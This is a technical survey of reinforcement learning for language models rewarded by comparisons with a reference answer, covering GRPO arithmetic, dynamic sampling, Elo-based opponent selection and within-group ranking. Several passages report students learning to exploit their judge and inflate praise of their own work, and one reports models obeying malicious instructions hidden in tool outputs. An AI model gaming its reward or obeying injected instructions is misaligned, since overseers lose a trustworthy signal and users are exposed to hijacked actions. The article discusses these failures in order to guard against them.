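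Suppose eight losing answers range from 200 to 900 tokens in steps of 100, and the penalty is 0.0001 per token. The rewards range only from −0.02 to −0.09, but the shortest answer has an advantage of +1.53 and the longest −1.53. A penalty ten times smaller would give practically the same advantages. *APR* (2026) derives this result for groups in which every answer is correct. The result also holds for groups in which every answer loses, provided the penalty covers losing answers.

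Normalization also gives every group the same sum of squared advantages, which is eight for a group of eight. At a 2% win rate, about 85% of the batch's total would therefore come from groups in which every answer lost and only length separated them. The developers might think they are training the student to beat the teacher when they are mostly training it to write shorter losing answers.

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that adding a length penalty reduced the task reward at every strength they tried, because the models quickly learned to shorten their answers. They also tested the length reward from Kimi k1.5, which penalizes long answers even when they are wrong, and training collapsed. Their models weren't graded against a stronger teacher, so these results show that a length term can dominate training, but not how fast it would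 at a 2% win rate.

Multiplying the task reward by a length factor, as they propose, avoids the problem if a loss scores exactly 0, because the product is still 0. If a loss scores −1, the smaller factor given to longer answers brings their reward closer to 0, so the algorithm favors the longest losing answer.

Dr. GRPO keeps the penalty at its original size. In the example, the shortest losing answer has an advantage of only 0.035, compared with about 0.875 for a lone win in another group. Dropping the division can cause problems, though. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to use software tools. They found that without the division, the model learned to make correct calls just as well but didn't reliably learn the required format.

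Their own method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately and then applies the weights. With a weight of 1 for the verdict and 0.1 for length, groups with unanimous verdicts would supply only about 5% of the total squared advantage at a 2% win rate, instead of 85%. But they found that models often concentrate on an easy reward whatever its weight. They describe a safer option, which is to grant the easy reward only when the harder one passes a threshold, for example by giving a brevity bonus only to answers that win.

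DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, avoids the takeover by removing unanimous groups before the update. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, penalizes very long answers but checks only correctness when deciding which groups to keep. An adaptation that checked whether total rewards differ would keep nearly all the unanimous groups, because their answers differ in length.

### Why PPO and REINFORCE have the same problem

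Some methods don't compare answers within a group. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second model to predict the reward for each prompt, while REINFORCE with a baseline subtracts an estimate of the average reward, perhaps from earlier steps. If the estimate is 0.02, eight losing answers each have an advantage of −0.02 instead of zero.

When every answer loses and gets the same penalty, the student is still updated, but the penalty doesn't distinguish better losing answers from worse ones. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so pushing every answer down equally has no effect on average. The update in any one step depends on which answers the student happened to write, so it is mostly noise.

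Subtracting a baseline reduces noise without changing the average direction of training, which is towards a higher win rate. But a low win rate barely responds to small improvements. Its slope, $p(1-p)$, is about 13 times smaller at a 2% win rate than at 50%. GRPO's division helps only slightly, because the average update with eight answers is still about nine times smaller by Bay and Yearick's formula.

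*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result. If nearly all the answers a model is likely to write for a prompt earn the same reward, that prompt's average contribution to training is close to zero, even if the reward is very low. The contribution can't exceed a constant times the 2/3 power of the reward's standard deviation. At a 2% win rate, this limit is 43% of its value at a 50% win rate, and the actual contribution can be much lower. The same limit applies to PPO at the start of each round of updates.

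To check that the cause wasn't just a lack of rewarded samples, they built small classification tasks in which they could calculate the average update exactly. They first trained each model to spread its guesses over several labels, then rewarded only one label. On some examples, they rewarded a label the model had learned not to guess. Reinforcement learning made very little progress on those examples, even with exact updates, while supervised training on the correct labels solved them quickly.

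They found the same problem in three of the seven datasets in GRUE, a benchmark of text-generation tasks. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, PPO reached a training reward of only 0.101. Three higher learning rates, three higher sampling temperatures and three settings that encouraged more varied output all did worse. A higher learning rate enlarges every prompt's update, so prompts with almost no signal still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

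Supervised training on good answers before PPO raised the reward to 0.537. With only 1% of the labeled examples and 40% of the usual training steps, the final reward was still 96% of what the full supervised phase achieved. This suggests first training a student that always loses on some of the teacher's answers. That would help only if the student then won often enough for the verdicts to vary. The evidence also comes from small, old models.

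#### An accurate reward can still be a poor one

Accuracy isn't enough to make a judge useful for reinforcement learning, even if it correctly calls every comparison a loss. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the reward's variance to the power −1/3. Going from a 50% win rate to 2% would make this minimum time about 2.3 times as long.

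They then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with RLOO, a version of REINFORCE that compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. The reward functions included five ordinary reward models and one that ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave all the answers similar scores. Its scores had a variance of 0.111, compared with 0.630 for the reward model with the most varied scores, which ranked only 66% of the student's answer pairs correctly. The student's true quality nevertheless improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model.

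Across all the reward functions, the rise in true quality after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.834 with variance and −0.283 with accuracy on the student's own answers. The negative correlation doesn't mean inaccurate rewards are better, since the researchers had deliberately built one accurate reward with low variance, and the best predictor they tested combined variance with accuracy. With longer training, the less accurate rewards also stopped helping sooner and could make the student worse.

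Losses to a strong teacher are harder to train on than the similar scores in this experiment, because identical verdicts show no difference between answers. The scores still ranked the answers, and GRPO could have magnified the small differences by dividing by the standard deviation.

The best reward model also varied between students, as the theory predicts. Similarly, the best reference for a ranking depends on the models being ranked.

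### What more samples cost

The simplest option is to keep the same teacher and sample until there are enough wins. The table shows the expected results at a uniform 2% win rate, starting from a batch of 64 prompts with eight answers each. A prompt is usable if it has at least one win and one loss.

| Method | Answers to generate and judge | Usable prompts | Answers per usable prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
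| Ordinary GRPO | 512 | 9.5 | 54 |
| DAPO, refilling the batch | 3,430 | 64 | 54 |
| 35 answers per prompt | 2,240 | 32 | 69 |
| 114 answers per prompt | 7,296 | 58 | 127 |
| Adaptive allocation, at best | 512 | about 10 | about 50 |

None of these methods can do much better than 50 answers per usable prompt, because a win takes 50 answers on average.

#### Discarding unanimous groups

DAPO's dynamic sampling discards every group of samples that all get the same verdict and draws new prompts until the batch is full. In the original experiments, adding it raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 maths competition from 42 to 50. The model was getting every sample right on a growing share of prompts, so it had already mastered many of the discarded ones. With a student that always loses, dynamic sampling would discard the prompts the student most needs to learn from.

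The amount of extra sampling needed varies. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports generating up to three to nine times as many samples per batch. Jia and colleagues used dynamic sampling while training their judge for creative writing and eventually discarded over 95% of the prompts. Training became so slow that they stopped before the judge's accuracy had levelled off.

The benefits aren't certain either. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), with groups of eight, later training went worse with dynamic sampling than without it. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that using the same group size for every prompt tends to discard hard prompts and concentrate training on moderately difficult ones.

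When a student is far behind its teacher, the prompts that dynamic sampling keeps may be mostly trivial. In the earlier example, where a trivial tenth of the prompts supplied most of the wins, about two-thirds of each batch would come from that tenth.

Jia and colleagues use a stricter filter when they train their writing model. They use the reward of +1 or −1 directly as the advantage, so if all eight answers to a prompt lost, training would make all eight less likely. To prevent this, they drop any prompt whose average reward is above 0.6 or below −0.6. With eight answers per prompt, this removes prompts with one win or none, which protects against isolated false wins. Against an outside teacher with a 2% win rate, it would remove 99% of prompts.

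#### Using larger groups

A larger group is more likely to contain at least one win, and if it does, it often contains several. But a group must be very large before its average update approaches what unlimited sampling would give. Bay and Yearick calculate that reaching 95% of that level takes 11 answers at a 50% success rate and 69 at 5%. At 2%, their approximate formula gives 128, though it tends to underestimate the number for very hard prompts.

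Larger groups also amplify false wins. A lone win in a group of 64 has an advantage of 7.9, three times what it would have in a group of eight. If the total number of answers in the batch stays the same, that answer has about three times as much influence on the update.

#### Moving samples between prompts

Giving easy prompts fewer samples and hard prompts more makes better use of a fixed budget. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples in stages and stops once an answer is correct. If every answer fails, it replaces one of them with an earlier correct answer to the same prompt, if there is one.

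Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, choose which prompt to sample next after seeing each result. In one of their examples, Llama 3.2 3B first solved a question about babysitting pay on its second attempt and a question about sit-ups on its tenth. Eight attempts at each would have produced no update from the sit-up question, because all eight would have failed. Four attempts at the babysitting question and 12 at the sit-up question would have made both usable.

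Adding the method to ordinary GRPO improved accuracy in all 14 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.15 to 11.2 percentage points. The gains were larger on datasets with a wider mix of difficulty. The method would do little for a student that wins 2% of the time on every prompt, because there are no easy prompts to take samples from. Only about ten of 512 answers will win, however the developer divides them among the prompts.

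If the win rate varies across prompts, sampling winnable prompts more often can produce more updates. But *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes that choosing prompts can only direct sampling to those that already provide a training signal.

#### Prompts with no wins

When every sampled answer to a prompt loses, none of these methods shows which one was best. DAPO drops the prompt, and the other methods keep sampling in case a later answer wins.

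If the student can never beat the teacher on a prompt, every sample in the group will lose, however large the group is. Identifying these prompts also takes many samples, since ruling out a win rate of even 1% requires about 300 straight losses on each prompt.

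## Choosing and replacing the reference during training

A reference that suits the student at the start of training becomes easier to beat as the student improves. If the reference starts 200 Elo points ahead, the student wins 24% of its comparisons. After the student gains 400 points, it wins 76%, and after another 200 it wins 91%. By then, nearly half of all groups of eight contain only wins, which add as little to training as groups that contain only losses.

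A moderately strong reference therefore stays useful longest. If the student and the reference had started equal, the student would have reached a 76% win rate after gaining only 200 points. This supports Xu and colleagues' argument that a good reference leaves the student more room to improve, as long as the student can sometimes beat it from the start.

### References that became too easy

Reflection ran into uniform wins while training Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes training a conversational version of the model on general-knowledge and advice questions, each with one reference answer that stayed fixed throughout training. The student earned close to the maximum reward from the start when weak models wrote the references, and by the end of training when mid-sized models wrote them.

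Several models answered each question, and the team ranked those models in a fixed order of priority. The reference for each question was the first answer in that order whose factual claims were correct and up to date. The team dropped the 2.6% of questions that had no such answer. Without this fact-checking, a judge might mark the student down for contradicting a confident mistake in the reference.

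The judge compared the student's answer with the reference on nine attributes, including correctness, coverage, focus and tone, and gave one of five verdicts. The team had also tried having the judge score each answer on its own, but the scores within a group covered only about a quarter of the reward range. Preference logits, the numbers behind the judge's choice of verdict, offered a finer-grained reward, but during training they gave nearly the maximum reward for tiny differences in quality, or for none.

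The team needed three versions of the recipe to get steady progress. In the first, ratings peaked early and then collapsed as the student learned to exploit the judge. The second used a stronger judge and stronger references, and ratings levelled off early. The third fixed the remaining exploits, and ratings rose throughout training. Because the team changed the judge and the references together, these runs don't show how much the stronger references helped.

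#### Improving the student before training

Developers can start with a better student instead of choosing an easier reference. Better supervised fine-tuning raised the Beam student's win rate against GLM-5.2 (fixed at 1000 on the team's in-house scale) from about 24% to 37% before any reinforcement learning, a gain of about 100 Elo points.

The starting win rate doesn't fully determine how fast the student improves. The team also rewrote the reasoning in its fine-tuning examples to be shorter and less formulaic. The student's starting rating didn't change, but its ratings then rose much faster under the same reinforcement learning recipe.

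The Beam team found that the spread of rewards within each group was a better guide to progress. Its model of training is

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$$

Here $R$ is the average reward, $t$ is training time, $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of rewards within a group, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant the team fitted on a single run. The average reward rises quickly when the answers in a group earn different rewards and stops rising when they all earn the same. Across 318 runs, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on the best reward the student could reach by sampling repeatedly.

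Those runs covered many kinds of reward and didn't compare different references. Even so, the result suggests choosing a reference by how much the rewards vary within groups, which can be estimated from only a few dozen groups.

### Choosing opponents by rating

In *Elo-Evolve*, Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the reference during training works better than keeping the same one. They trained a student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO on plain wins and losses, using Qwen3-14B as the judge. The pool of references contained Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B. All three had answered every prompt before training began, so adding references didn't slow training.

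The student and each opponent have an Elo rating, and the software picks an opponent for each prompt at random, favoring those rated close to the student:

$$P(\text{opponent } k) \propto e^{-|R - R_k|/T}$$

Here $R$ is the student's rating, $R_k$ is the opponent's, and the temperature $T$ controls how strongly the software favors opponents rated close to the student. The student started at 1350, and the opponents were rated 1400, 1700 and 2000. With $T$ set to 200, the student would meet the 14B model on 79% of prompts at the start, the 32B model on 18% and Qwen3-8B on 4%. As its rating rose, it would meet the stronger opponents more often.

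The weak point is the opponents' ratings, which were estimated from the opponents' size and presumed ability. The published algorithm updates only the student's rating, so it never corrects a bad estimate for an opponent.

#### What happened with fixed opponents

Zhao and colleagues also trained the student against one opponent at a time, including some from outside the pool. The table shows the student's win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after 500 steps. The last column gives win rates adjusted for answer length.

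| Opponent in training | Assigned rating | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 1350 | 33.4% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 37.6% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1400 | 48.2% | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1700 | 51.2% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2000 | 46.5% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | – | 47.8% | 31.9% |
| Chosen by rating | 1400–2000 | 51.2% | 38.0% |

The unadjusted win rates fit the idea that a reference can be too weak or too strong. The student gained most from the 32B model, less from Qwen3-8B, the highest-rated opponent, and least from the 1.5B model. Training against a copy of the student's starting model also worked well, with win rates between 44.5% and 49.2% at the three checkpoints.

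After the length adjustment, the pattern nearly disappears. The 1.5B and 32B opponents gave almost the same result, and at steps 100 and 300 the adjusted win rate was higher with the 1.5B model than with any of the four larger opponents. A rule in the experiment may partly explain this. An answer earned no reward if it was more than 300 words longer than the opponent's, so the student had to write shorter answers against opponents that wrote short ones. Some of the apparent benefit of a strong opponent could come from the student being allowed to write longer answers.

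The differences between the stronger opponents are also small. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, and Zhao and colleagues report only one result for each set-up. The 13.6-point difference between the 1.5B and 32B opponents is too large to come from the choice of test prompts, but the 3-point difference between the 14B and 32B opponents could be chance.

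Choosing opponents by rating did no better than always using the 32B model on the unadjusted measure, but did about 2.5 points better after the adjustment. On MT-Bench, used here with a judge scoring conversations out of ten, the student trained this way scored 7.82, slightly below the untrained student's 7.84. The clearest practical advantage of choosing by rating is that developers don't have to know in advance which opponent will work best.

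#### How strongly to favor close ratings

The researchers tried three temperatures. At 20, the student was paired almost only with the closest-rated opponent, which changed abruptly from the 14B model to the 32B model around step 500, then to Qwen3-8B by step 600. The student's AlpacaEval win rate later fell from 50.8% to 43.6%. At 200, the opponents changed gradually and performance stayed strong. At 2,000, each opponent appeared on 30% to 40% of prompts throughout, and the results were consistently worse.

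Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall at the lowest temperature to Qwen3-8B getting worse, but Qwen3-8B's answers were written before training and never changed. The scores they cite as evidence come from the student that trained only against Qwen3-8B, so something about long training against that opponent may have caused the fall. That would be a reason to use several opponents, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

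The student's own rating wasn't a reliable measure of quality either. It was highest, at 2400, in the run whose AlpacaEval score collapsed. At the middle temperature it ended at 2300. At that rating, the student would win about 85% of comparisons with Qwen3-8B if both ratings were accurate. By then the pool no longer had any opponents evenly matched with the student.

#### A weak replication of Direct Nash Optimization

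The comparison also included Direct Nash Optimization, with Qwen2.5-14B as the fixed opponent. After 500 steps the student won 32.5% on AlpacaEval, slightly less than before training. Rosset and colleagues had reported large gains with the original method, but they chose pairs by score and required a minimum gap between the two scores. The description of the replication mentions only winning and losing answers.

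Zhao and colleagues see the poor result as evidence that a fixed opponent limits learning. But GRPO reached 48.2% with the same fixed opponent, so the difference must come from something else, such as the training method or the choice of pairs.

### Matchmaking by even odds

Choosing opponents during training has a longer history in game-playing AI. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, used prioritized fictitious self-play. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this method draws opponents from a pool with probabilities that depend on $x$, the learner's win rate against each one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes two common weightings, $(1-x)^p$, which favors the hardest opponents, and $x(1-x)$, which favors those of roughly equal strength.

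The table shows how often each weighting would choose five opponents, with $p$ set to 2.

| Learner's win rate against the opponent | Share with $x(1-x)$ | Share with $(1-x)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 37% |
| 10% | 14% | 31% |
| 25% | 29% | 22% |
| 50% | 39% | 10% |
| 90% | 14% | 0.4% |

The even-odds weight is the same expression as the Fisher information of a verdict. A weak student graded only on wins and losses needs this weighting because favoring the hardest opponents would make it lose nearly every comparison again. A learner in a long game, however, may still pick up useful skills while losing.

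*Alpha-Kitten* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) used even-odds matchmaking to train agents for the card game Exploding Kittens. The software calculated win rates from the last 50 games against each opponent. It gave every opponent a small minimum weight and treated new ones as evenly matched. It also picked opponents uniformly 30% of the time, which kept the estimates for rarely chosen opponents from going out of date.

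Even so, the learners in the GRPO runs ended up winning between 66% and 82% of their training games. The pool was mostly older copies of the learner, plus some weak fixed opponents, so it often contained no evenly matched opponent. 66% is closer to even than it looks, because the learner always moved first and the first player won 63.4% of games between trained agents. The equivalent problem for language models is a pool of references that all write worse answers than the student.

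The choice of opponents also affected which opponents the agents learned to beat. The recipe that most often played fixed outside opponents produced the agents hardest for outside opponents to beat, but those agents averaged 17.7th of 20 in a tournament against other trained agents. A student that trains against a single model's answers could likewise learn to beat that model in particular.

Other evidence for close matching is modest. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), card-playing agents improved most when they trained against their current selves, so their opponents improved too. With one algorithm, an agent trained this way won 32.5% of games against the strongest test bot, compared with 29.9% for an agent trained only against that bot and 28.8% for one trained against its own earlier versions.

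#### An inconclusive test with language models

In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*, Hahn, Feng and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models answer the same prompt while the other models in the pool scored the answers. They compared four ways of pairing eight models on MATH, a set of competition maths problems. Their single-model baseline solved 85.7% of the problems.

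| Pairing rule | Rounds of training | MATH score |
|---|---|---|
| Close ratings first, wider gaps later | 2 | 87.8% |
| Always the closest ratings | 2 | 87.5% |
| Wide gaps first, closer ratings later (default) | 8 | 86.5% |
| Always the widest gap | 2 | 86.1% |

Always choosing the widest gap did worst, as expected from the even-odds argument, but the scores differ by at most 1.7 percentage points. A single MATH score in the paper's main experiments has a margin of error of about 2 points. The default also trained four times as long as the others, so its result isn't directly comparable.

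Hahn and colleagues think the top result suggests that moving gradually to harder opponents helps. However, their rule uses only the size of the rating gap, so for the strongest model in the pool, a wide gap means a much weaker opponent. In addition, when they train with GRPO, the reward comes from the other models' scores, not from beating the opponent. We can therefore learn little from this test about how strong a reference should be when the reward is the verdict of a comparison with it.

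### Do strong references help or hurt?

Some of the evidence favors strong references. The Beam team needed stronger models' answers to keep the reward from saturating, and in Elo-Evolve the 32B opponent gave a much higher unadjusted win rate than the 1.5B one. But Huang and colleagues' small Llama student often lost all eight comparisons with GPT-4o on a prompt, and Jia and colleagues warned that an exceptionally strong reference can make the student lose every comparison even when the student wrote the reference itself.

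The student's win rate on each prompt could explain both. Beam was a large model that could surpass a mid-sized reference, while the Llama student was far behind GPT-4o, so "strong" meant something different in each case. If so, a reference would help whenever it moved the student's win rates closer to 50%.

The published data fit this explanation but don't test it directly. The ratings in Elo-Evolve imply that the untrained student would win 43% of its comparisons with the 14B model, 12% with the 32B model and 2% with Qwen3-8B. If the 2% figure were right, 83% of groups of eight would contain only losses. Yet training against Qwen3-8B raised the student's AlpacaEval win rate from 33% to 44% within 100 steps, so the gap between the two models was probably much smaller than the ratings imply.

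Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the student beat each opponent, and the Beam report doesn't give starting win rates against its references. A proper test would train the same student against several references, with the same judge and the same length limit each time. It would record the share of prompts with both wins and losses, then check whether that share predicted the student's improvement better than the reference's strength did.

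Until someone runs that test, the case for matching references to the student rests mainly on the arithmetic of GRPO. That arithmetic is solid for uniform verdicts, but it is a much weaker basis for judging whether a 30% win rate is better or worse than 50%, since a stronger reference might also teach the student something that a weaker one doesn't.

### When to replace a reference

The simplest schedule replaces the reference at fixed times. *Self-Evolve With a Reference* (2026), which trains agents to use software tools, copies the latest version of the agent at the start of each round and uses that copy as the reference until the next round. The agent therefore starts each round evenly matched with its reference. But if training makes the agent worse, the next reference will be worse too, which is one reason *RRC* (2026) takes its references from a model that doesn't change.

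The schedule can instead depend on the learner's win rate. *ColosseumRL* (2019), a set of multiplayer games for training agents, replaced the opponents with newer copies of the learner once the learner's average win rate reached a threshold. The researchers tried thresholds of 50% and 80%, and the lower one led to faster replacement.

The same idea can work with a ladder of reference models. The following schedule is an illustration, and its thresholds are reasonable starting points, not tested optima:

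1. Choose four references about 200 Elo points apart, with the teacher at the top. Store each one's answer to every prompt and remove answers with factual errors.
2. Before training, sample eight student answers to each of 50 prompts and compare them with every reference, which takes 1,600 comparisons. Start with the reference that the student beats closest to 40% of the time, provided that at least two-thirds of the prompts have both wins and losses.
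3. During training, compare all eight answers to a prompt with the same reference. Otherwise an answer could earn a higher reward just because it met a weaker opponent.
4. Track the win rate over the last 640 prompts, or ten batches of 64. When it passes 65%, move up to the next reference. If it drops below 20%, move back down.
5. Make each change gradually, switching a quarter of the prompts at a time.
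6. Adjust individual prompts as well. If all eight answers lose, use the next weaker reference when that prompt comes up again, and if all eight win, use the next stronger one.

The 50-prompt pilot is larger than the ten-prompt pilot for rankings because it must also show how the wins are spread across prompts. In step 4, averaging over 640 prompts keeps the margin of error below about 4 points, even if all eight answers to a prompt always get the same verdict. Step 6 needs no extra comparisons. At a 37% win rate, eight losses in a row happen only 2.5% of the time, so they are a fairly good sign that the reference is too strong for that prompt.

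The table follows a student that starts 700 Elo points behind the teacher. Ratings are relative to the teacher's.

| Reference's rating | Student's rating at the start of the stage | Win rate against the reference | Win rate against the teacher | Student's rating at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −600 | −700 | 36% | 2% | −492 |
| −400 | −492 | 37% | 6% | −292 |
| −200 | −292 | 37% | 16% | −92 |
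| 0 (the teacher) | −92 | 37% | 37% | – |

If the win rate were the same on every prompt, at most about 3% of groups of eight would be unanimous before each switch. With the teacher as the reference from the beginning, 87% would be unanimous at first. The difference would be smaller on real prompts because their difficulty varies.

Few training runs would need every reference in the ladder. The best fixed opponent in Elo-Evolve raised the student's unadjusted AlpacaEval win rate by the equivalent of about 130 Elo points. Beam finished about 135 points above the level its improved fine-tuning had reached before reinforcement learning. A student that started with a 37% win rate against its reference and gained 130 points would finish at about 55%, so one well-chosen reference could last for the whole run.

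The student can improve faster on the training prompts than on new ones, which may be why the mid-sized references in the Beam project stopped being useful. A rising win rate can also mean that the student has learned to exploit the judge, as *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found. Developers should therefore have people check a sample of answers before moving to a stronger reference.

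Replacing references also makes the training win rate misleading as a measure of progress. At each switch, the win rate drops from 65% to 37%, even though the student hasn't changed. The Beam team tracked progress separately by comparing each version of the model with six fixed models, ranging from weak to strong, on 455 prompts and fitting Bradley-Terry ratings to the results. It also collected new human ratings every two weeks to check that its automated judge still agreed with human raters.

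## Rewards that do not require beating the teacher

When a student always loses to the teacher, developers can switch to a weaker reference. They can also change the reward so that an answer earns credit for being the student's best attempt, or for losing by less than the student's other answers.

Suppose a student writes eight answers to a history question, labelled A to H from best to worst. A contains one wrong date, H misreads the question, and all eight lose to the teacher's answer. Suppose also that the judge always picks the better of two student answers and sees each pair in only one order.

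### Comparing the student's answers with each other

#### One random answer as the reference

In Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), Jia and colleagues pick one of the student's own answers at random and compare the rest of the group with it. They decided against using a good answer from an earlier training step because the student would soon have surpassed it.

The example takes seven comparisons. If D is the reference, A, B and C get +1 and the rest get −1, including D, which can't beat itself. The rewards don't show that A is better than C. If A is the reference, every answer gets −1, so the rewards again don't distinguish between the answers. Their filter for lopsided groups would drop the prompt whenever A, B or H is the reference. With the other five references, the rewards separate an average of 14 of the 28 pairs.

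BRPO raised a base model's score on the team's own writing test from 1.23 to 3.84, while GRPO with a conventional reward model reached 2.83. The conventionally trained model also learned to praise its own work, adding explanations roughly seven times as long as the BRPO model's. However, the two runs used different judges as well as different algorithms, so comparing them doesn't show how much the random reference helped.

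#### Every pair

Comparing every pair gives a full ranking. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train models to use software tools safely. The student made four attempts at each task, and GPT-4o compared each of the six pairs once, in random order. An attempt earned 1 for each win and 0.5 for each tie.

Comparing each of eight answers with every other takes 28 comparisons. A wins seven, B wins six, and so on down to H, which wins none. The advantages are evenly spaced from +1.53 for A to −1.53 for H.

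Agarwal and colleagues also trained a version with a judge that labelled each attempt separately as "appropriate" or "inappropriate". That version followed malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs 44% of the time, compared with 33% for the version trained on comparisons. The version trained on comparisons also refused more harmful tasks (87% against 79%), but this difference could be due to chance, because six repeat runs ranged from 75% to 94%.

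Comparisons can stop being informative too. During training, the share of pairs that the judge called a tie rose from about 50% to 75%. At 75%, all six pairs would tie in 18% of groups if ties were independent. The true share of such groups is probably higher, because two answers that both tie with a third will often tie with each other.

*RRC* also counts wins within the group. Its baseline reward is the judge's probability that an answer beats a single reference written by the student. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, counting wins instead raised the trained student's AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 35.8% to 38.7%. Deciding each pair by eight votes raised it to 40.0%, but this takes 224 judge calls for each group of eight answers.

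The student can even be its own judge. In *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B wrote four answers to each prompt and judged each pair four times, twice in each order. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 52.4% to 59.9% with no outside model in training. The method also rewards the judge for verdicts that agree with the overall ranking of the answers. This encourages consistency, but not necessarily accuracy, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would be perfectly consistent. Ou and colleagues guard against that bias by counting only comparisons between answers of similar length.

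#### Tournaments

A tournament can rank the answers with fewer comparisons. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five tournament layouts while training an agent to plan trips, and preferred a seeded knockout. The student writes one answer at temperature 0, and the judge compares the others with it to get a rough order for seeding. In the first round, the top seed meets the bottom seed, the second meets the second-last, and so on. For a group of eight answers, seeding and the knockout take seven comparisons each, or 14 in total.

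With correct seeding, A comes first and B second. C and D lose in the semi-finals and E to H lose in the first round, and scores from earlier matches determine the order among answers eliminated in the same round. Without seeding, A and B would meet in the first round one time in seven, and the second-best answer would finish in the bottom half.

The agent's average win rate against answers from strong commercial models rose from 16.4% to 32.5% with the seeded knockout. Comparing all pairs gave 32.9%, and using the temperature-0 answer as a single reference gave 27.8%.

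The knockout's lead over the single reference came from one of the five task types, finding nearby places, where the knockout had a win rate of 69.9% and the single reference 41.3%. On the other four, the knockout averaged 23.2% and the single reference 24.4%. With only 50 test prompts per task type, these results are weak evidence that any one layout is better, but even the layout that used the least compute improved the agent considerably.

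#### What relative rewards leave out

Comparisons within a group show which answer is best, but not whether any of them is good. If all eight answers misread the question, training would still reinforce the most polished one.

GRPO ignores the overall level of the rewards, but developers still need that level to decide which answers are good enough for rejection sampling. They can get it by occasionally comparing answers with a fixed reference.

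Forced rankings can also turn noise into training signal. Zhang and colleagues convert ranks into rewards, so the top answer always gets 1 and the bottom answer 0. If all eight answers were equally good, a random ranking would produce advantages as large as one based on real differences. Allowing ties reduces this problem.

#### Repairing cycles

When the judge compares every pair, its verdicts can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. *Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several judge models on sets of four answers. On average, 4.9% of the sets contained a cycle, and the worst judge produced one in 6.7%. A set of four contains four trios, while a set of eight contains 56. If every trio had the same independent chance of forming a cycle, the average rate would imply that about half of all sets of eight contain at least one.

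Suppose the judge wrongly prefers C to A but gets every other pair right. A, B and C then have six wins each, so they earn the same reward. Liu and colleagues remove the smallest set of verdicts that breaks every cycle, then score each answer by its remaining wins minus its losses. Removing C's win over A restores the correct order. But removing A's win over B or B's win over C also breaks the cycle and gives a wrong order.

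Repeated votes can help identify the mistake. *RRC* accepts the most one-sided verdicts first and discards any later verdict that would complete a cycle. If A beat B by eight votes to none, B beat C by seven to one, and C beat A by five to three, it would discard C's win.

The benefits of repair seem small. Liu and colleagues' student scored 52.7 on Arena-Hard v2 with repaired verdicts, 51.6 when the software broke cycles at random, and 51.2 with plain win rates. Each figure is the best score from two training runs, so the differences could be partly luck. In *RRC*, repair added 0.6 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 with a small judge and 1.9 with a larger one. Repair needs no extra judge calls, though, so there is little reason to skip it.

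### Using several references

Outside references can also rank the losing answers if some of the references are weak enough to lose. Suppose one reference falls between B and C in quality, another between D and E, and a third between F and G. A and B beat all three, C and D beat two, E and F beat one, and G and H beat none. These 24 comparisons separate all but four of the 28 pairs. Adding the teacher as a fourth reference would take eight more comparisons and separate no additional pairs, because every answer would lose to it.

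This method also keeps a fixed standard. The answers in the example beat 1.5 references on average, and if that figure later rises to 2.5 on the same prompts, the student has improved.

*RRC* tests a similar method, called anchor-guided ranking. A fixed model writes eight reference answers for each prompt, and each student answer earns 0.1 for every reference it beats. The references differ in quality only because the model's answers vary, not by design.

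With the 8-billion-parameter judge, the student's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 39.4%, or 41.3% with eight votes per comparison, compared with 35.8% for the probability-based reward. In a test with a smaller judge and equal numbers of judge calls, anchor-guided ranking reached 35.8% and the baseline 32.8%, so more judging alone doesn't explain the gain.

Eight to 16 references gave most of the benefit. With 256, performance levelled off or fell slightly, perhaps because many of the references were nearly the same.

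*RRC* presents anchors as a less compute-intensive alternative to comparing all pairs, but for a group of eight they require fewer comparisons only with three references or fewer. Eight references take 64 comparisons, while all pairs take 28. Anchors require fewer comparisons in larger groups, such as 32 answers, where eight references take 256 comparisons and all pairs take 496. The reported training times were nevertheless shorter with anchors (10.6 hours against 13.2), so the number of comparisons wasn't the main factor in training time in that set-up.

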